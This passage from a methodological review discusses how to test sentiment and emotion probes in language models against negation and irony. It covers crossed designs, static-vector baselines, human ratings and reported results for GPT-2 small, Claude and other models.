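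$$I=\tfrac12\left[s(\text{PP})+s(\text{NN})-s(\text{PN})-s(\text{NP})\right].$$

$I$ is −0.1 and 0.2 in the two invented layers, so addition would describe both fairly well. $I$ also includes some unwanted effects. In the negation set, both contradictory versions contain "not" and both ordinary ones contain "really", so if "not" lowers every score by a fixed amount, $I$ changes but $L$ and $E$ don't. A fixed effect of Ben's grammatical role would also change only $I$, because he is the subject of the first sentence in PP and NN and comes last in PN and NP.

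### What averaged static vectors predict

A test of implied emotion should be too hard for a method that can't use word order, such as Barenholtz's average of static word vectors. In such an average, each word has a fixed score $w$.

Take the negation set first. All four versions have $n$ words, and going from "really" to "not" changes the sentence's score by

$$\frac{w(\text{not})-w(\text{really})}{n},$$

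whichever adjective follows. If "not" has negative associations, it might push "not happy" below zero, which would look like a successful reversal. But "not sad" would then move down by the same amount, when it ought to move up. Negation can't reverse both adjectives in an average, and putting the four scores into the formulas gives

$$L=\frac{w(\text{happy})-w(\text{sad})}{n},\qquad E=0.$$

A researcher who tests only negated positive words can miss this, because they never see the score for "not sad".

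The zero depends on the sentences having equal length. If the ordinary version is "Lena was happy" and the negated one is "Lena was not happy", the extra word dilutes the adjective's contribution to the average. Both negated sentences move closer together, and it looks as if negation had weakened both emotions. When the ordinary version has $n$ words and the negated version has $n+1$,

$$\frac{E}{L}=\frac{1}{2n+1}.$$

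For "happy" against "not happy", $E$ is a third of $L$, even though an average cannot represent negation. For the six-word sentence "After the call, Lena was happy" and its negation, $E$ is a thirteenth of $L$. Dilution can therefore look convincingly like partial understanding, though it can never make $E$ larger than $L$ and so can't produce a false overtaking layer. It also affects language-model probes that average over all the tokens in a sentence, so for those probes the versions should have the same number of tokens as well as words.

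Opposing perspectives are protected completely: "Ben won against Anna" and "Anna won against Ben" contain the same words, so $E$ is exactly zero.

Ironic praise is less protected, because the words that describe the bad event stay visible. Let $g$ and $b$ be the summed word scores for the good and bad events, and $p$ and $c$ those for the praise and the complaint. If all versions have $n$ words,

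$$L=\frac{p-c}{n},\qquad E=\frac{g-b}{n}.$$

If the event words are more strongly charged than the remark, $E$ exceeds $L$ and the average seems to account for irony. "The kitchen burned down. 'Lucky me,' she said" would probably get a negative score only because "burned" outweighs "lucky".

*Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses sarcasm to test a sentiment score that moves a robot's face. Each of its 200 sets has three versions: praise after a favourable event, the same praise after an adverse event, and a literal complaint after the adverse event. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a scale from −1 to 1, the sentence's score was 0.19 lower on average when the praise followed the adverse event, and the score at the main positive word in the praise was 0.22 lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the situation rather than fixed word associations. The positive word's own static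 vector can't explain the drop, since it is the same in both versions. But the words for the event differ, and the model processes them before it reaches the praise, so a running average of static vectors could also fall.

Their sets have no NP version, so $L$ and $E$ can't be calculated without assuming that the two effects add. On that assumption, $E$ is about 0.19, and $L$ would be the gap between ironic praise and literal complaint, which was under 0.15 in 81.5% of the sets. That suggests a small word effect, although 0.15 is a loose threshold when the effect of interest is 0.19. Mock complaints about good news are rarer than ironic praise, which may be why test sets leave them out, but $E-L$ depends equally on both.

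There are two ways to keep the individual words in an ironic item from revealing its emotion. One is to score candidate events with static vectors and keep pairs with nearly equal scores. The other is to reuse the name swap. "Priya got the leave and Sam got the night shifts" and "Priya got the night shifts and Sam got the leave" contain the same words, and "Lucky me," said Priya, can follow either, so the average again gives $E=0$. However, the model must then track who got what as well as recognize irony, so a failure could come from either task.

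Beating an average over a sentence's words rules out only methods that ignore word order. A model could still store negative associations for a common phrase like "not happy" without having any general way to process negation. Some sets should therefore place the negation further from the emotion word, as in "Nobody who saw Lena after the call would have called her happy".

### Choosing the words and controls

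A contradictory item needs words whose polarity is clear outside the sentence. Öhman and Mohammad asked students to judge 50 words alone and later in two sentences each, choosing from "Positive", "Negative", "Both" and "Neither". In isolation, 23.2% of the judgments were "Both". Words that readers find ambivalent are better left out, because they have no firm polarity for the implied emotion to contradict. Seeing a word in a sentence changed the student's judgment in 56.8% of cases, but Öhman and Mohammad had picked most of the words for their sensitivity to context, so the figure can't be generalized to English as a whole.

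Judgments still changed 19.9% of the time for four control words whose sentences were meant to preserve the usual reading, so one person's judgment is not enough to establish a word's polarity. The people who rate the words alone should not see the sentences first, because the sentences could influence their ratings.

The remaining words should not give away the implied emotion. In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) banned about seventy expressions from a collection of scenes about two people with opposite feelings, including "happy" and "angry" but also physical cues such as "smiles", "glares" and "slumped shoulders". Contradictory items need some charged words, so a writer can't ban them all, but should still be careful with cues that favour the right answer. If Priya rolls her eyes as she says "Lucky me", a probe can succeed by associating eye-rolling with annoyance,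 whereas "she said" provides no such cue.

PP and NN are the affirmative controls. They show how the probe responds when the words can be taken at face value, while neutral controls show how it responds when there is no emotion to find. The neutral versions in *AIPsy-Affect* are a good example to follow because they keep the characters, setting, objects, sentence structure and approximate length. For Lena, the neutral controls could be "After the call, Lena was not upstairs" and "After the call, Lena was still upstairs". If their scores differ, "not" itself affects the score.

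Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) matched the length of their phrases in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* by using "really" and, where they wanted no modifier, a row of hash signs. Their human readers responded more slowly to phrases with hash signs than to phrases with two real modifiers. In a language model, hash signs may bring associations from web pages and code, so a real word is safer. An intensifier such as "really" may raise PP and lower NN, which would increase $L$ and $E$ equally. It can't affect which of them is larger, because neither contradictory item contains it.

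### Rating the experiencer's emotion

The sentence writer's own opinion of what a sentence implies isn't enough, particularly for negation. Zuanazzi and colleagues had 78 people rate phrases on six scales between opposites, including "sad" to "happy". Negation moved the ratings towards the opposite adjective but never all the way. Average ratings rose from "bad" to "not good" to "not bad" to "good", and ratings of the negated phrases varied more. Feedback on their answers might have taught participants the expected interpretation, but 55 new participants who received no such feedback gave the same pattern.

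If these ratings are treated as probe scores, $E$ is larger than $L$ because "not bad" is rated above "not good". But $L is also positive, because "not good" is above "bad" and "good" is above "not bad". A probe that matched human readings exactly would therefore have a positive word effect on negation items, and this should not count as a failure. Researchers should instead calculate $E$ and $L$ from the human ratings of each set and compare the probe's share $E/(E+L)$ with the human share. Without ratings, they also cannot tell whether $E$ exceeds $L$ because the model processes context well or because the item writer combined mild words with drastic events. For the same reason, they should compare overtaking layers between models only on the same items.

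The question to raters has to name the person whose emotion they are judging, as in "How does Ben feel at the end?" If raters judge the sentence as a whole, one about a glorious final that Ben loses has no correct answer. Bommana and colleagues had two annotators label each person separately, and the annotators agreed well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.827, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they chose from five positive emotions for one person and five negative emotions for the other, so the kappa measures agreement on which emotion each person felt, not on who was happy. In a contradictory sentence, whether the emotion is positive or negative matters most, and raters have to choose that themselves.

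Raters also need a way to say that a sentence is unclear. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) tested how well 513 users of X recognised the emotions behind literal and sarcastic posts, and included the answer "Uncertain" as a measure of ambiguity. The posts' writers had labelled the emotions themselves, so the study could also compare readers' answers with the intended emotion. Invented sentences have no such writer, so agreement among raters has to define the implied emotion. Some raters might read "Poor me" after good news as genuine self-pity, for example. If raters disagree about one version, the researcher should rewrite or drop all four, because dropping only that sentence would leave the set unbalanced. The researcher has to do this before anyone looks at the probe scores.

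### Templates, topics and intervals

Filling one sentence frame with many adjectives produces a large test set with little variety, and the results of Tigges and colleagues on template reviews carried over poorly to real reviews. A negation test should therefore vary the subject, the tense, the kind of negation and the distance between "not" and the emotion word, and report results for each template separately. In sentences about a winner and a loser, each name should appear in both roles, in case the model associates one name with success.

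Topics also need to be chosen carefully. *AIPsy-Affect* has six for each emotion, from financial betrayal to caregiving, because Keeman decided the original three were too few. Some of the test's topics should not appear in the texts used to build the probe. Bommana and colleagues generated two versions of every scene but released only one, partly because near-duplicates allow information to leak between items. The crossed design needs all four versions of a scene, so if a researcher uses any of them to choose a layer or token, all four should be left out of the final test.

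The unit of analysis is the set. For set $i$, calculate

$$d_i=s_i(\text{NP})-s_i(\text{PN}),$$

whose average over sets is $E-L$, and base the confidence interval on how much $d_i$ varies from set to set. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 sets have a mean $d$ of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 3.1. The standard error is $3.1/\sqrt{60}=0.4$, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.4. If each sentence had twenty tokens and the researcher counted every token as a separate observation with the same spread, the interval would shrink to between 1.4 and 1.8. That precision is false, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and twenty readings of one sentence say little about how the next sentence will behave.

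Sets that share a topic or template aren't fully independent either. For his emotion stories, Barenholtz drew a random sample of whole topics 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and took the interval from the spread of the results. The same procedure works for templates if there are enough of them. Sixty sets built from three templates can support a conclusion about those templates, but they are weak evidence about negation in general.

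It helps to estimate in advance how many sets are needed. With Keeman's original 96 vignettes, some tests of how emotions are arranged in activation space had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.009 in cosine similarity, but the differences he observed were between 0.001 and 0.005. A pilot with a few dozen sets gives a rough standard deviation for $d_i$, from which one can calculate how many more to write.

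## Negated emotion words

If Lena was not happy, she might have been sad, but she might also have been bored, calm or furious. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, note that "not alive" means "dead", but "not tall" doesn't always mean "short". Most emotion words are like "tall", so a probe that scores "not happy" the same as "sad" is wrong, though less wrong than one that scores it the same as "happy".

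A single ratio can describe how a probe responds. Let $s(w)$ be the score of a sentence with the emotion word $w$ and $s(\text{not }w)$ the score of its negation, both measured from the score of a matched neutral sentence. Then

$$R=\frac{s(\text{not }w)}{s(w)}$$

is 1 if the probe ignores the negation and between 0 and 1 if negation weakens the score. It is 0 if negation cancels the score, and negative if negation reverses it. At $R=-1$, the negated sentence scores exactly as far from neutral as the original, on the other side. The right value depends on the word, and human ratings give a rough idea of what it should be.

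### What people take negated words to mean

In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) collected judgments of 1,621 positive and negative English words and 1,586 phrases that combine such words with modifiers like "not", "might" and "very". Annotators saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score, from −1 to 1, is the share of times they picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative. Ten people judged each set of four, and scores from two random halves of their answers correlated at 0.98.

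Negation lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.791. These are large changes, since people notice differences from about 0.07 upward. Of the 336 negated phrases in this comparison, only "never better" moved the wrong way. It belongs to a striking trio:

| Word | Score alone | Score after "never" | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.556 | −0.542 | −0.97 |
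| easy | 0.598 | −0.112 | −0.19 |
| better | 0.486 | 0.666 | 1.37 |

The three words have similar scores on their own, but adding "never" reverses one score, roughly cancels another and strengthens that of "better", because "never better" is an idiom for "excellent". A probe that ignored the negation would score "never better" almost correctly but be far off on "never good".

These ratios assume that zero is neutral, which the rating method doesn't guarantee. Each judgment adds a point to one term and subtracts a point from another, so the list averages about zero whatever the terms mean. If the list leans positive, a neutral term will score a little below zero. "Never easy" could therefore be neutral, while "never good" is almost certainly negative. The size of a shift, such as 0.926, doesn't depend on the zero point.

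The word "not" lowered the scores of 45 positive words by 0.959 on average and raised those of 14 negative words by 0.735. By those averages, a positive word at 0.6 would fall to about −0.36, while a negative word at −0.6 would rise only to about 0.14. "Not happy" should therefore be moderately negative and "not sad" close to neutral. Participants in a study by Zuanazzi and colleagues gave ratings in the same order, placing "not good" below "not bad".

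These values also suggest a target for the crossed design, in which $L$ is the effect of the words on the score and $E$ is the effect of the implied emotion. Suppose that the two words score $a$ and $-a$ in the affirmative, and that negation lowers the positive one by $p$ and raises the negative one by $n$. The definitions of $E$ and $L$ then give

$$\frac{E}{E+L}=\frac{p+n}{4a}.$$

With $a=0.6$ and the shifts for "not", the share is 0.71. The share is 1 if negation fully reverses both words, which is a larger shift than people make. If negation cancels both words, so that $p=n=a$, the two effects are equal and the share is 0.5. The probe is then at the threshold for an overtaking layer, and small errors will decide which side it falls on, even though cancelling is a sensible response to many negated words.

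Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings are only a starting point for emotion probes. Their annotators judged how positive isolated phrases were, and the phrases didn't say who felt the emotion. A rating of how positive "not happy" is may not match how Lena feels.

Phrases from film reviews show how much depends on what the negation applies to. Zhu and colleagues took 2,261 negated phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose human annotators had scored every phrase in every sentence. They then tried to predict the score of each negated phrase, such as "isn't very good", from the phrase without its negation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average errors on the test phrases were:

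| Method of prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.280 |
| Reverse the score | 0.148 |
| Shift the score by a fixed amount | 0.145 |
| Use a separate shift for each negation word and polarity | 0.139 |
| Neural network given the words and the phrase's human score | 0.106 |

The two simple rules roughly halve the error of random guessing, but guessing the average score every time would have been a harder baseline to beat. Compared with a fixed shift, distinguishing the negation words and the polarity of the phrase cuts the error by about 4%, while taking the phrase itself into account cuts it by 27%. A test that negates only "happy" is therefore weak evidence about how negation affects "proud" or "calm".

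### Reversal in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues tested negation on GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers. They wrote 27 examples containing a negated word, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", and compared the sentiment score at that word in the 1st and 10th layers. Since "Don't" comes before "doubt", the activation at "doubt" can reflect the negation. They repeated the measurement with directions from all five of their fitting methods (the counts below follow from their percentages):

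| Fitting method | Scores that changed sign | Median size of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27 of 27 (100%) | 86% |
| Distributed alignment search | 26 (96%) | 107% |
| K-means | 26 (96%) | 69% |
| Mean difference | 24 (89%) | 45% |
| Principal component analysis | 21 (78%) | 44% |

Tigges and colleagues give no formula for the size of a reversal. Most likely, 100% means that the score ended as far from the mean as it started, on the other side. If so, $R$ was typically between −0.44 and −1.07, which ranges from a partial reversal to a complete one. The percentage can't be the total change relative to the original score, because a score has to change by more than 100% to change sign, and the lowest medians are below 50%.

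The size of the reversal depends heavily on the fitting method. The directions from logistic regression and mean difference were almost the same in the first layer (cosine similarity 0.991), yet one gave a median reversal of 86% and the other 45%. Two unit vectors with that similarity differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2(1-0.991)}\approx0.13$, so their scores for the same activation can differ by up to 13% of the activation's length. That is a large difference if the sentiment score is only a small fraction of that length. The sign changes are more consistent across methods, so they are more trustworthy than the sizes.

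A more serious weakness is the lack of a control. Tigges and colleagues describe no matched affirmative sentences for the 27 examples, so there is no "I doubt it" to set beside "Don't doubt it". Activations are running totals, so with $\mathbf{u}_m$ for the update that layer $m$ adds at the word and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ for the sentiment direction, the change in the score is

$$s_{10}-s_1=\sum_{m=2}^{10}\mathbf{u}_m\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}.$$

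Some of these updates might occur even without a negation. For instance, later layers might remove part of a word's original vector after using it. If they removed too much, "doubt" would turn positive in any sentence. Subtracting the change at "doubt" in an affirmative sentence from the change in the negated sentence would isolate the effect of the negation.

The equation uses one direction for both layers. Tigges and colleagues fitted the direction in the first layer, applied it unchanged to all the others for their layer-by-layer picture, and seem to have done the same for the 27 examples. This makes the two scores comparable, but it assumes that the direction still represents sentiment at layer 10. If the model represents sentiment along another direction by then, the score may measure only what is left on the old one. Layer 10 did have a usable sentiment direction of its own, since K-means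 fitted there correctly sorted 92% of new adjectives, compared with 33% at the last layer. Repeating the test with a direction fitted at layer 10 would show whether the reversal depends on using the old one.

Individual neurons provide better evidence that GPT-2 small processes negation. One neuron that adds to the sentiment direction activates on "hesitate" after a negation. For this neuron, Tigges and colleagues compared the matched sentences "I would not hesitate" and "I would always hesitate", and traced the difference in activation to a few earlier components. One of these, an attention head, attends from "hesitate" to the previous token if that token is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". Another neuron activates on negative words that follow contractions like "didn't". So at least part of the reversal is probably a response to negation. But a head that attends to the previous token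 can't explain how a model would handle a "not" several words earlier.

### Cancellation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts in which a user reports feeling a certain emotion with prompts in which the user reports not feeling it. They scored both with the vector for that emotion. Their text and the caption of their graph describe different tokens:

| Token | Early layers | Late layers |
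|---|---|---|
| the emotion word | both versions have similar positive scores | the affirmative score stays high and the negated one falls to near zero |
| "now", at the end of the user's statement | the two versions already differ | no separate description |
| the colon before the model's reply | little emotional content and no clear difference | the two versions differ |

The early difference at "now" is consistent with the late one at the emotion word. In early layers, the activation at "happy" is still close to the word's own vector, which is the same in both prompts. "Now" has no emotional meaning of its own, so its score depends more on what attention has copied from earlier tokens, and even a small contribution from "not" can separate the two prompts.

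That early difference is weak evidence that the model has combined "not" with the emotion word, because "not" might lower the score by the same amount whatever word follows it. Neutral controls such as "not upstairs" would show whether it does.

The late fall at the emotion word is more convincing. The affirmative score stays high in the same layers, a comparison the 27 GPT-2 examples lack. A fixed effect of "not" also can't explain a fall that holds for every emotion, because the scores for a text sum to zero before any rescaling, both for Anthropic's 171 emotions and for the eight in the Qwen models. If "not" lowers some scores, it must raise others. To use this argument, a researcher has to test many emotions, both positive and negative.

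Given the same constraint, a useful follow-up would be to check which scores rise when the happiness score falls. A large rise in sadness would mean that the model treats "not happy" much like "sad", while small rises across many emotions would fit a simple denial of happiness. Sofroniew and colleagues describe only the score of the negated emotion.

They call their results similar to earlier findings on sentiment, and in both models the effect of negation appears at the emotion word as processing continues. But in GPT-2 small the score usually ended on the other side of the mean, while in Claude it ended near zero.

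### Why one score might reverse and the other fall to zero

The kind of direction could account for this difference. This is an inference from how researchers build the directions, and neither group tested it.

A sentiment direction runs from positive to negative, so a mildly negative phrase gets a negative score. The vector for happiness also contains some sentiment, but much of it is what distinguishes happiness from pride, calm and the other emotions. Negating happiness removes that part without replacing it with anything specific.

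A toy example shows how large the difference can be. Each activation has two components, one for sentiment and one for what is specific to happiness. "Happy" is (1, 1), and "not happy" is (−0.4, 0), which is mildly negative and has no happiness-specific component. The sentiment direction is (1, 0), and the happiness vector is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1.

| | "happy" | "not happy" | $R$ |
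|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Happiness vector | 1.37 | −0.2 | −0.15 |

For the same two activations, negation clearly reverses the score on one direction and nearly cancels it on the other, the happiness vector. If "not happy" had a small happiness-topic component, such as 0.23 instead of 0, its score on the happiness vector would be exactly zero.

*Gemotions*, a replication of the Anthropic study on Google's Gemma4-31B, gives this account some support. Sentiment, the main axis of variation among its 171 emotion vectors, explained only 32% to 39% of the variance in each of the 11 layers it covers. The most nearly opposite pairs of vectors included "disturbed" and "smug" (cosine similarity −0.80) but not "happy" and "sad", so a sentence that moves away from "happy" has no single opposite emotion to move towards.

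The choice of words may be the best of the other possible explanations. The examples that Tigges and colleagues print include "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain". Negating these words, like negating "alive", comes closer to stating the opposite than negating "happy" does. Someone who never fails succeeds, so the score should fully reverse for "never fail", but a score near zero may be right for "not happy". The models also differ enormously in size, which is another possible explanation. A score near zero means "neutral" only if neutral sentences also score zero.

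A researcher could separate these explanations by scoring the same sentences on both a sentiment direction and a happiness vector in one open model, using words like "happy" and words like "fail". If the kind of direction explains the difference, negating "happy" should reverse its score on the sentiment direction and cancel it on the happiness vector. If the words explain it, negation should affect "happy" and "fail" differently on both.

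Much of the groundwork for testing emotion vectors with negation exists. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) built all 171 emotion vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from 205,200 stories. In 9 of 12 scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, the intended emotion scored highest among 12 candidates. That reproduction covers the first part of the Anthropic study, and the negation test is in the second. *Gemotions* doesn't list a negation test among its experiments either. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors across all layers of Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, which is useful for following negation from layer to layer. Anyone who reuses Hong's pipeline should check the scale of the scores, because the report describes some of them as cosine similarities, which must lie between −1 and 1, but gives a range of −1.5 to 2.

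### Scope, double negation and indirect negation

"Not feeling happy" and "Don't doubt it" are easy cases, because the negation comes just before the phrase or word that it denies. Other forms have received much less attention:

| Form | Example | Human ratings | Probe tests in GPT-2 small or Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation | not happy | Kiritchenko and Mohammad; Zhu and colleagues | yes, in both |
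| Double negation | not uncertain | none in these two studies | one example, in GPT-2 small |
| Understatement | not bad | Zuanazzi and colleagues | one neuron, in GPT-2 small |
| Indirect negation | barely, less | both studies, for a few words | none reported |
| Distant or misleading scope | I don't think she is sad | none in these two studies | none reported |

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence that it denies. In "I don't think she is sad", "not" belongs grammatically to "think", but people usually understand the speaker to mean that she isn't sad. "I don't know that she is sad" has almost the same structure but leaves open whether she is sad. If "she isn't sad about the exam", she may still be sad about something else. A model that applied every "not" to the next emotion word would interpret only the first of these sentences correctly.

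Pairs with identical words, such as "Lena was happy, not sad" and "Lena was sad, not happy", make good scope tests, because a probe has to link "not" to the right adjective to tell them apart. A harder pair is "The call did not make Lena happy" and "It was not the call that made Lena happy". Both have "not" before "happy", but the second presupposes that Lena was happy and negates only the cause. Raters should confirm these readings, since the first sentence could also be true if Lena was happy for another reason.

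Tokenization can affect tests of double negation. Some tokenizers may split "unhappy" into "un" and "happy". A score at the second token then starts from the vector for "happy", so a high score for "not unhappy" in early layers may come from that word rather than from the two negations cancelling out. Tigges and colleagues report that "uncertain" changed from negative to positive in "I am not uncertain", but the figure they cite shows "I don't like you" instead, so readers can't check the example there.

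Two negations also don't have to add up to a plain positive. People who call themselves "not unhappy" usually mean something weaker than "happy", so a score slightly above neutral would be appropriate. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's annotators gave "did not harm" a score of 0.194, well below the 0.653 for "favor". GPT-2 small has a neuron that activates strongly on "but" after "not bad", which suggests that the model treats the phrase as a step in an argument. This activation doesn't show whether the sentiment score for "not bad" is suitably mild.

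Some words and phrases negate without containing "not" or "no". "Less" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.835 on average, nearly as much as "not" did. In the film reviews, Zhu and colleagues found that "barely", "unlikely" and "superficial" shifted sentiment about as much as ordinary negation words. "Would have been" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.491, about half the effect of "not". The similar phrase "should have been" negates the wedding day in Maya's sentence, so a test limited to "not" would miss this kind of negation.

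"Lena failed to enjoy the party" is a weak test of negation because "failed" is itself negative, so a probe that only averages the words may get the answer right even though "enjoy" is positive. "The delay failed to annoy Lena" is a better test because it implies that Lena was not annoyed, but "failed" and "annoy" are both negative, so a probe that depends on word polarity should score it as clearly negative. Including both kinds of sentence keeps a probe that only responds to the negative meaning of "failed" from being mistaken for one that handles negation.

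## Ironic praise and concealed feeling

A negated sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" that shows the emotion word doesn't apply, but ironic praise usually has no such word. The speaker says something positive about a bad event and expects the hearer to realise that the praise is insincere. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who calls a £718 phone bill "a lovely email to wake up to". Only the clash between "lovely" and the bill reveals the irony, so a reader has to know that people dislike large bills.

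Liu and colleagues define a statement as sarcastic when its words express a sentiment that clearly doesn't suit the situation, so the speaker probably means the opposite. They define irony more broadly, to include sarcastic praise, mock agreement and deadpan understatement, so the same sentence can be both sarcastic and ironic.

### Whose feeling the score reflects

Suppose Sam breaks the boiler and Nora says, "Brilliant work, Sam." A probe score could track the literal evaluation, which is positive. It could track what Nora feels, which might be annoyance, contempt or amusement. It could also track what Sam probably feels when he hears her, such as embarrassment. Before looking at any scores, a researcher has to decide which of these the probe should measure.

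Nora's feeling may not be simply negative. If she is teasing a friend, she may be both annoyed and amused, and a sentiment score near zero could be correct. Separate emotion vectors are more informative because they could distinguish teasing from contempt. Sofroniew and colleagues have vectors for "annoyed", "contemptuous" and "amused". When they sorted their 171 vectors into ten clusters, the first two fell into a large group of hostile emotions, while "amused" shared a cluster only with "playful".

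Comparing the same praise after a good event and a bad one doesn't isolate Nora's feeling, because the event changes too. In a second version of Anthropic's Tylenol test, the user reports feeling great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" score rose, although the user was equally cheerful at both doses. They attribute the rise to the model's assessment of the situation rather than the feeling the user expresses. A happiness score could similarly fall after Sam breaks the boiler because a broken boiler is bad, whatever Nora feels about it.

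The user who took 8,000 mg is sincere but mistaken about a bad event. Giving Nora a mistaken belief separates her feeling from the event. Each of these openings can precede "'Brilliant work, Sam,' she said":

| Opening | Praise | Nora's likely feeling | Sam's likely feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam had fixed the boiler. Nora knew he had fixed it. | sincere | pleased | proud |
| Sam had broken the boiler. Nora knew he had broken it. | ironic | annoyed | embarrassed |
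| Sam had broken the boiler. Nora thought he had fixed it. | sincere but mistaken | pleased | uneasy |
| Sam had fixed the boiler. Nora thought he had broken it. | ironic but mistaken | annoyed | hurt |

Write $s(-+)$ for the mean score when the event is bad and Nora believes it is good, and likewise for the other versions. The effect of her belief, $B$, and the effect of the event, $V$, are

$$B=\tfrac12\left[s(++)+s(-+)-s(+-)-s(--)\right],$$

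$$V=\tfrac12\left[s(++)+s(+-)-s(-+)-s(--)\right].$$

It follows that

$$B+V=s(++)-s(--),\qquad B-V=s(-+)-s(+-).$$

Comparing sincere with ironic praise therefore gives only the sum of the two effects. A probe that tracks Nora's feeling should have a large $B$ and a $V$ near zero. A probe that tracks the event should show the reverse, and for one that tracks only the literal praise, both effects should be zero.

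The two mistaken versions contain exactly the same words, so an average of static word vectors gives them the same score, halfway between those of the sincere and ironic versions, and $B=V$. A probe that tracks Sam's feeling might also have $B$ close to $V$, but it would score both mistaken versions nearly as low as the ironic one, because Sam is happy only in the sincere one.

These items are harder than ordinary irony items because the model must track a false belief. A researcher should also ask the model what Nora thinks happened. If it answers wrongly, a failure on the emotion score is weak evidence about how it handles irony. The event comes before the praise in all four versions, so the model can use it when processing "brilliant".

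*Emo-H2A*, the sarcasm test for a robot's face, measures a sentiment score on ironic praise, and the score was lower when the praise followed an adverse event. But its speakers are never mistaken, so the drop corresponds to $B+V$ and may reflect the event alone. Accuracy at classifying posts as sarcastic can't settle the question either, because a model could recognise sarcasm while its happiness score stayed high if the label and the score depend on different directions.

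### Steering models towards irony

Liu and colleagues looked for directions that make a model write figuratively. They covered idiom, metaphor, simile, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages, using four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each category and language, they averaged the activations at the last token of up to 500 figurative examples and subtracted the average for an equal number of literal image captions. They added the resulting direction to the model's activations on a literal prompt that asked it to continue a sentence. Another language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether each continuation belonged to the intended category.

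The table gives the percentage of English continuations in three categories, before and after steering (the earlier figures follow by subtracting the reported gains):

| Model | Sarcasm | Irony | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4 → 1.8 | 0.2 → 2.8 | 35.2 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2 → 7.8 | 0.6 → 11.0 | 40.8 → 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.0 → 4.6 | 2.2 → 3.6 | 57.0 → 66.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B-Instruct | 5.2 → 3.0 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 60.8 → 68.8 |

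Steering significantly increased sarcasm in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and language with sarcasm data. When Liu and colleagues applied a direction from one language to prompts in another, sarcasm rose by only 1.0 percentage point on average (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6), compared with 5.1 points for irony and 17.2 for metaphor. They suggest that sarcasm needs more context than the single sentence the model is given to continue. For instance, a caption about a plane taking off offers little to be sarcastic about.

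The image captions are also a poor contrast for irony because the English irony examples come from tweets, so the resulting direction may partly represent tweet style. Liu and colleagues tested for this in two of the models by taking literal examples from the same sources as the figurative ones, then steering on 100 Wikipedia sentences per language. In Qwen3-8B, the average gain for irony rose from 2.3 to 13.5 points, so tweet style is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The result for sarcasm was much weaker, and neither kind of direction added more than one sarcastic continuation per hundred in any of the eight combinations of model and language.

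The best evidence that an irony direction can represent more than vocabulary comes from Qwen3-32B. Steering with a direction averaged from the other five languages raised the rate of English irony to 31.4%, compared with 11.0% for the direction built from English. Removing the component that the English direction shared with this average lowered the rate to 0.2%, slightly below the unsteered rate. English words can't explain this, although words with similar meanings in different languages may have similar activations. In the other three models, the averaged direction did about as well as the English one, or slightly worse.

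All of these results concern the text that models generate, so they don't show what happens to an emotion score when a model reads irony. Even a perfect irony direction would not be enough to identify the speaker's feeling. In the crossed design, the two contradictory items, "Lucky me" after bad news and "Poor me" after good news, are both ironic. If irony adds the same vector to both, the shift cancels out of the word effect $L$ and the implied effect $E$, as a fixed effect of "not" does. To represent the feeling correctly, the model has to combine irony with the polarity of the words, so that irony lowers the score for praise and raises it for complaints. A probe trained on ironic praise alone could succeed on such praise by treating all irony as negative, but it would then misclassify mock complaints.

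One could test for a connection by adding an irony direction while a model reads "Brilliant work, Sam" without any description of the event. Llama 3.1 8B would be convenient because Hong has already built emotion vectors for it. The researcher should measure the emotion score in layers after the one where they add the direction. At that layer itself, the change in the score is just the projection of the irony direction onto the emotion vector, which doesn't show how the model uses irony.

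### Probes for rhetorical questions

Rhetorical questions resemble irony in that their literal form, a request for information, doesn't match their purpose. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the preceding tweet, and 971 from Reddit, each with its surrounding paragraph. For each collection, they fitted three probes to the last-token activations of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, using the difference of means and two trained classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

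The trained classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. Probes trained on one collection and tested on the other still reached about 0.7 to 0.8, which usually counts as successful transfer. However, Yao and colleagues compared the passages that each probe ranked as most rhetorical. They divided the number of passages in both probes' top 20% by the number in either, and the result was often below 0.2. A ratio of 0.2 means that the two probes share a third of their top passages, while two random selections would share a fifth on average.

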